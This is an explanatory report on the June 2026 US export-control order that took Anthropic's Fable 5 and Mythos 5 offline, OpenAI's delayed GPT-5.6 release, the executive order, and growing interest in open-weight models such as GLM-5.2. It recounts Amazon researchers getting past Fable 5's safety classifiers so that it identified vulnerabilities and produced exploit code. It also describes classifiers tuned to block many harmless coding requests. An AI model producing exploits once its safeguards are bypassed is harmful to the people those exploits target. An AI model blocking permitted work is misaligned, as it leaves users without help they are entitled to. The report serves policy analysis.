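# The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models and the growing interest in open-source AI

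## Closed models, open models and the events of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government restricted access to the newest AI models of two American companies. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and gave them first to a small group of partners known to the government. On July 9 *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an article by the news agency AFP in Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News, reported that these moves had sparked growing interest in open-source AI, especially from China. By then the Commerce Department had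 withdrawn its order and Fable 5 had been available again for eight days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the same day the article appeared.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that computes with them. Closed and open models differ in who holds that file.

A closed model runs only on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company working with the developer. Users send text to those computers and get text back. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5 through its own website and programming tools and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Businesses usually connect their software to a closed model through an API, an interface for sending it requests. They pay by the token, a unit of text about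 three quarters of an English word long. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of its three new models, and $30 per million tokens the model produces, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

Since every request passes through machines that the developer or its partners control, access can end within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The company announced the shutdown the same day. Customers had no copy of Fable 5, but they kept access to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

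Control of the machines also lets a developer put filters around a model. Anthropic uses safety classifiers with Fable 5. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 then either refuses the request or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The June 12 order followed from a report of a jailbreak in Fable 5, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

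The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing the model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, did this with GLM-5.2 on June 16, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) that the model had 753 billion parameters and took up 1.51 terabytes. Nine providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Almost all of them charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A customer who loses access to one of these providers can move to another, which nobody could do with Fable 5 on June 12.

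The other route is self-hosting, which means running the downloaded model on hardware one owns or rents. The model's page on the download site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.2* (2026), includes commands to start a server with an API compatible with OpenAI's. A company whose software already uses that format can therefore switch to the self-hosted model with fairly small changes.

AFP describes a released open model as something that no company or government can take back, which is true of copies people have already downloaded. But many people who use a model of this size rely on a host, because its 1.51-terabyte file is far too big for an ordinary computer. A small firm will usually rent access, and a government can order a host within its reach to stop providing it. One open release also doesn't guarantee another. AFP notes that Meta, once a loud advocate of open models in the United States, has stepped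 back from them. An open-weight model frees users from depending on a single company that can cut off their access. It also lets whoever runs the model decide whether to put safeguards such as classifiers around it.

AFP and much of the press use "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. Strictly, open-source software comes with its source code, so that others can inspect and rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code, but a developer can publish the weights while withholding both. With only the weights, a user can run the model and train it further, but cannot reproduce it or find out what it was trained on. "Open-weight" is still the more exact term when discussing who can withdraw access, because a user who has the weights can keep running the model even if the developer stops offering it.

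### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the Anthropic directive, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text gives little support for reading the June restrictions as applications of the order.

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military and civilian networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

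Section 3, which deals with AI developers, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process would test how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and set a threshold above which the NSA director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development met the threshold, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

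In the signed order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners". Accounts of the order often get this wrong. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, describes the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, the government would see the model first, the partners next and the public last, with no limit on how long the partners' stage may run. A developer that followed the framework could therefore wait well over 30 days before selling its model to everyone.

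Participation is voluntary for developers. Section 3(c) specifies that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that a White House official later cited the order as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing. The order's wording is narrower, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

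An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department require such licences, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Transfers to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as exports, which is how the June 12 directive could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lawyers dispute whether the statute covers access to a model over the internet.

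The June restrictions also differed from the order in their timing and in which agencies acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the deadline for the benchmarks and the framework at August 1, and on June 26 OpenAI said it was still helping the administration develop the framework. The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gave Commerce a consulting role through its standards institute. Yet Commerce issued the Anthropic directive, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models but isn't named in the order, tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release. OpenAI's limited preview resembled the sequence in section 3, with the government first and chosen partners second, but it happened before the formal process was in place.

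The Congressional Research Service also pointed to gaps in the plan. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and a voluntary scheme does not cover any major developer that declines to join.

### An administration that had opposed AI regulation

The order was mild, but it came from an administration that had spent its first year and a half removing rules on AI. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. In December 2025 he signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats as the forerunner of the June order.

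The closest precedent for the Anthropic directive was a rule that the same department had dropped. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for exporting advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced AI models. It applied only to closed models. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register refers to "closed-weight" models, and the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within Commerce, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements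 "would have stifled American innovation". It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it later, so the law firm Pillsbury describes the announcement as a planned rescission. In June 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, still referred to a policy of non-enforcement.

The White House was still reluctant in the spring of 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May it abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the June order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), quotes Trump as saying on May 21 that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft had proposed a review period of up to 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE,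 the White House cut it to 30 after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the result the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before deployment. This seems right as a description of presidential policy, but lower-level officials had been doing such work for longer. Anthropic says it has worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The real break came on June 12, when Commerce told one company, by private letter, which people could use its product. Commerce had earlier declined to enforce a published rule about where companies could send model weights. The legal forum Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic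 "Export Controls Directive"*, called the contrast with the earlier "hands off" approach "remarkable".

### The sequence of events

- June 2: Trump signs the executive order.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the general public, its first wide release of a model in the Mythos class, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of partners.
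- June 12: The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for all users.
- June 13 to 16: Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on June 13 and publishes the weights on June 16.
- June 26: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list and leaves the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day OpenAI begins its limited preview of GPT-5.6.
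- June 30: Lutnick withdraws the June 12 controls on both models, in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).
- July 1: Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide.
- July 7 to 8: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. The White House replies that OpenAI needed no clearance.
- July 9: AFP publishes its report of an open-source surge. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) records.

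The directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days. AFP's report, as carried by Hürriyet Daily News, describes the shutdown at length but does not mention that Fable 5 returned, so a reader could easily conclude that the model was still offline.

The timing leaves room to doubt AFP's account that the restrictions caused the surge. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few businesses can have built much on it. GLM-5.2 reached its first users one day after the directive, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, links that coincidence to the growing appeal of open models. But Z.ai must have trained a model of that size well before June 12, and would presumably have released it anyway. AFP also reported that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive, and that the big American developers'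 share of traffic on OpenRouter had been falling since January.

The restrictions may have caused the new interest in open models, sped up a move already under way, or coincided with it. If they caused it, use of open models should jump after June 12, most of all among customers who had lost a model or feared losing one. If they sped it up, the growth already visible in the spring should become faster. If the timing was a coincidence, the earlier trend should continue at about the same pace, and buyers should explain their choices by price or by the quality of GLM-5.2. Usage data alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a company frightened by the shutdown might download an open model as a backup and never use it.

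## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Officials in Washington had been uneasy about Anthropic's Mythos models for weeks before the June 12 order. Anthropic announced the first one in early April and said it was too good at finding software flaws to be released generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more American companies joined in consultation with security agencies, and that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

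Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The firm named in news reports has denied this. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls around this time, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off a telecoms company without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out on June 9. The administration was therefore already considering export controls when Amazon raised its concerns two days after the launch.

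Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, was meant to ensure that a user who got past the classifiers in some minor way would reach only harmless tasks.

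The government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually.

It is unclear whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). No formal procedure for approving a model existed at the time, so both descriptions may refer to the same conversations.

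### Amazon's warning

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to GeekWire. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later wrote that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

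Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call scheduled for another subject, and that White House officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

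At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Their names and exact concerns are not public, but the calls make it harder to attribute the shutdown to one investor's complaint. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency answered that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

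### The letter of June 12

Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met on the Friday morning. The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat.

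The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since there was time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the call with the 90-minute deadline came at 1 p.m. Eastern time. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the afternoon telling officials that the bypass was narrow. He asked for more time and information and did not agree to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House and was formerly its AI czar, later described this more harshly. He claimed that Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to pull the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

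The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular transfers. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it or transferring it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules define foreign persons as everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States.

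The controls applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could still legally serve Americans in the United States, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality while they were using the service. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off users abroad but not, for example, a German engineer in Boston. The order took effect at once, which left no time to build identity checks, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline for everyone.

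Lutnick apparently wanted this result. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick back after reading the letter and realising the models would have to come down, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. If the official is right, the administration used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans as well. That would fit the officials' accounts of the afternoon, in which they asked Anthropic to remove the model altogether and never proposed limiting it to US users.

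### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics.

Officials talked to reporters mostly about the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the crux was a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On the night of the order, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This second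 reason depends much less on the jailbreak, because it would apply to any sufficiently capable model that was publicly available.

An administration official's comments to Axios help explain why the order named only Anthropic's models. The official said that no other model exceeded the level Mythos had set, and that future models at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

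The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the evidence is thin. The claim comes from one person familiar with the matter, cited in Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. When the controls ended, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* still treated the claim as unconfirmed.

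In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. Licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well, but is-informed letters do not need their formal approval.

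Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick. Kessler's answer is more plausible if he meant the risks of Mythos-class models in general, which the NSA and others had been worrying about since the spring. The government has not published an evaluation of Amazon's finding or of those general risks.

### What Anthropic's comparison tests show

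Anthropic argued from the first evening that the finding was minor. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few simple flaws that were already publicly known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

On June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic published further details. It reported that several less capable models had identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's open-weight model, Kimi K2.7. Every model that Anthropic tried could also match Fable 5's single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest models.

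Anthropic is an interested party, and its account leaves out details that readers need to judge it. Anthropic does not say how many attempts each model needed or how precisely the testers told the models where to look. A flaw is much easier to find if you already know which part of a program contains it.

Some outside experts supported the company. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ordinarily ask an AI model. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to Axios, they wrote that other leading models had the same problem. It is unclear how many signatories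 had read the Amazon report, so the number of signatures supports the company less than it might seem.

If Anthropic's results are right, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not already get elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on Anthropic's list because the US government could not recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded, though it could have ordered American developers to withdraw all the others. Taking Fable 5 offline can have added very little safety as far as the reported flaws go.

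The tests are much weaker evidence of what else the technique could have unlocked. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do work that weaker models can also do. Someone with more time and a harder target might have used the same technique to get work that only a Mythos-class model can do, and running Kimi K2.7 on the original examples cannot rule that out. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution, and exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. That may well be correct, but Anthropic is judging its own filters, and the NSA seems to have reached a different conclusion.

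The comparisons also don't address Lutnick's stated fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so a spy with access to it would have had little need for a jailbreak. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's side of the dispute over what Amazon found. The government's wider concern was reasonable for a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release without safeguards, but officials never showed that this concern justified an immediate shutdown.

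### How the two sides settled

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and Cairncross and later went line by line through the model's behaviour with government specialists. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, a US official told Axios, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough and asked for more.

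Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, writing that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. Fable 5 stayed offline, and the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to its return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

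The model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more, which makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were. They could vet a list of a hundred organisations, whereas a public product depends entirely on its filters for safety.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and notifies the user. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The company also admits that the classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes the model slightly more obstructive for programmers, who were among its keenest users.

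The 99% figure applies to only one technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 will resist the next one. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, or with the anonymous US official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

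Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, tell the relevant agencies, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
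- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company says that these commitments partly continue its existing work with the government. The dedicated teams and computing power are the more concrete additions. According to The Next Web, Lutnick gave a shorter summary of the terms, saying that Anthropic would look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. The commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

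With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic has also begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. There was no agreed standard in June, which is part of the reason why one side could call the same finding trivial while the other called it a national security threat. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score means | A high score means |
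|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

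The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on capability gain and breadth. The company has not published enough to score it on the other two criteria. The capability gain criterion turns Anthropic's main defence from June into a general rule, since a jailbreak counts for less when a weaker model can do the same thing. As open-weight models like Kimi K2.7 improve, a jailbreak that looks serious today will therefore score lower, even though the jailbroken model will be just as capable as before.

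When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, only Fable 5 became available to everyone again. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), even though the licence requirement was gone. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

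The price of Fable 5 also changed. Anthropic had originally included the model in several subscription plans at no extra cost until June 22. After it returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it through July 7, after which they had to pay with usage credits. By July 9, when AFP reported the surge in open-source AI, a subscriber put off by Fable 5 might have been reacting to the new charge as much as to the shutdown.

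### Whether the administration singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court against the administration when the letter arrived. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibitions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

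News reports date Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk to either February or March because Hegseth announced it several days before he formally made it. On February 27, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation on X, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported the same day. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, according to an order from the appeals court in Washington, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on March 4.

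One of the Pentagon's arguments bears on the choice between closed and open models. Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum supplied most of the reasons, pointed to Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He doubted that the company could be trusted to keep its software working during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The Pentagon worried about depending on a developer that could change or withdraw its product. Many of Anthropic's customers would have the same worry in June because of the government's actions.

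Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts split over them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes both cases. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute 2–1. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy of AI regulation.

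Neither ruling concerns the June order, which came from a different department under a different law. But three months earlier, Lin, a federal judge, had found that one part of the administration punished Anthropic unlawfully, so the suspicion about June was not far-fetched. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that suspicion within hours of the shutdown. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

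Several facts support the suspicion that the order was not purely about security. It named only Anthropic, although Anthropic and several outside experts said that rival models could do the same things. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke", and an official complaining about the company's conduct told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible, the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix".

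Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Denials from the people accused are weak evidence, but the sequence of events gives them some support. Relations had been improving since April. The government had helped to test Fable 5 and let the launch go ahead, which officials looking for an excuse to hurt the company would have been unlikely to do. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic had also done more than anyone to persuade officials that Mythos was dangerous, and the security researcher Peter Girnus said in Kahn's article that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

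The order also looks less like a vendetta because officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI had no comparable feud with the White House. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties three days after its launch. Part of the difference is that Fable 5 was already in public use and Amodei had declined to pull it. The rest could reflect months of mutual distrust. The evidence does not establish that officials set out to punish Anthropic, but the earlier feud probably made them less willing to give Amodei the time he asked for.

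## Whether export law covers access to an AI model

Lutnick's order depended on a reading of export law that Commerce had never applied before. On that reading, Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner types a question and gets an answer, even though the model doesn't move. The rules in force in June 2026 probably do not support this interpretation. They give Commerce better grounds for controlling a model's weights, and some grounds for controlling dangerous answers. No court had ruled on the question when Lutnick withdrew the order.

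### The two powers Lutnick cited

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on one section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and one section of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Act.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code gives the Commerce Secretary the power to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. *§ 4817* requires the President to set up an interagency process to identify which technologies these controls will cover. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. They must also allow public comment. The Secretary may use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a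 licence.

So Congress did foresee letters like Lutnick's. But the power covers only technology that the interagency process has identified, and nothing public suggests that officials put Mythos-class models through it. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler said in July that no interagency review took place, which suggests that Commerce had not followed the process.

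As Congress worded the section, Commerce can skip the wait between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation, but it still has to identify the technology. The government's best reply is that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for a long public procedure. BIS could add that it requested comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but that is a weak basis for controlling two particular models more than seven years later.

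The regulatory power, section 744.22(b), does not have this problem. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item the regulations cover, if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement comes close to a ban.

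Both sections allow for is-informed letters. Ordinarily, a company works out whether it needs a licence by checking its product, customer and destination against the published rules. With an is-informed letter, BIS can immediately require one company to get a licence that those rules don't require. According to Just Security, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, usually to cover dealings with specific counterparties. The letter to Anthropic, however, applied to every foreign person in the world.

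The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might make a deemed export without anyone logging in to Claude, because an internal tool could send a foreign employee's request to the model through the API.

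### Whether a model is "technology"

The regulations cover physical goods, software and technology. In them, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Information outside that definition is not subject to the rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The definition contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the wording back to at least 1996, so it cannot have been meant to cover systems like Fable 5.

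Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a model's weights fit the definition best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive the weights of a closed model, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

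Lutnick's letter went further and controlled the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time Commerce had classed a model as controlled technology in its own right, as distinct from its weights or source code. Lutnick also did not identify any other item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

The government could try to avoid the definition by relying on Section 744.22(b), which applies to "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), including software. The software doesn't need to be on BIS's control list, since the regulations cover all items in the United States and all items of US origin. This argument is strong for copies of a model that leave the country but weaker for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. BIS expressly left out object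 code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. If a court decided that weights were more like object code than technology, the part of the order about foreigners in the United States would fail. Section 4817 would not help, because it also covers only technology.

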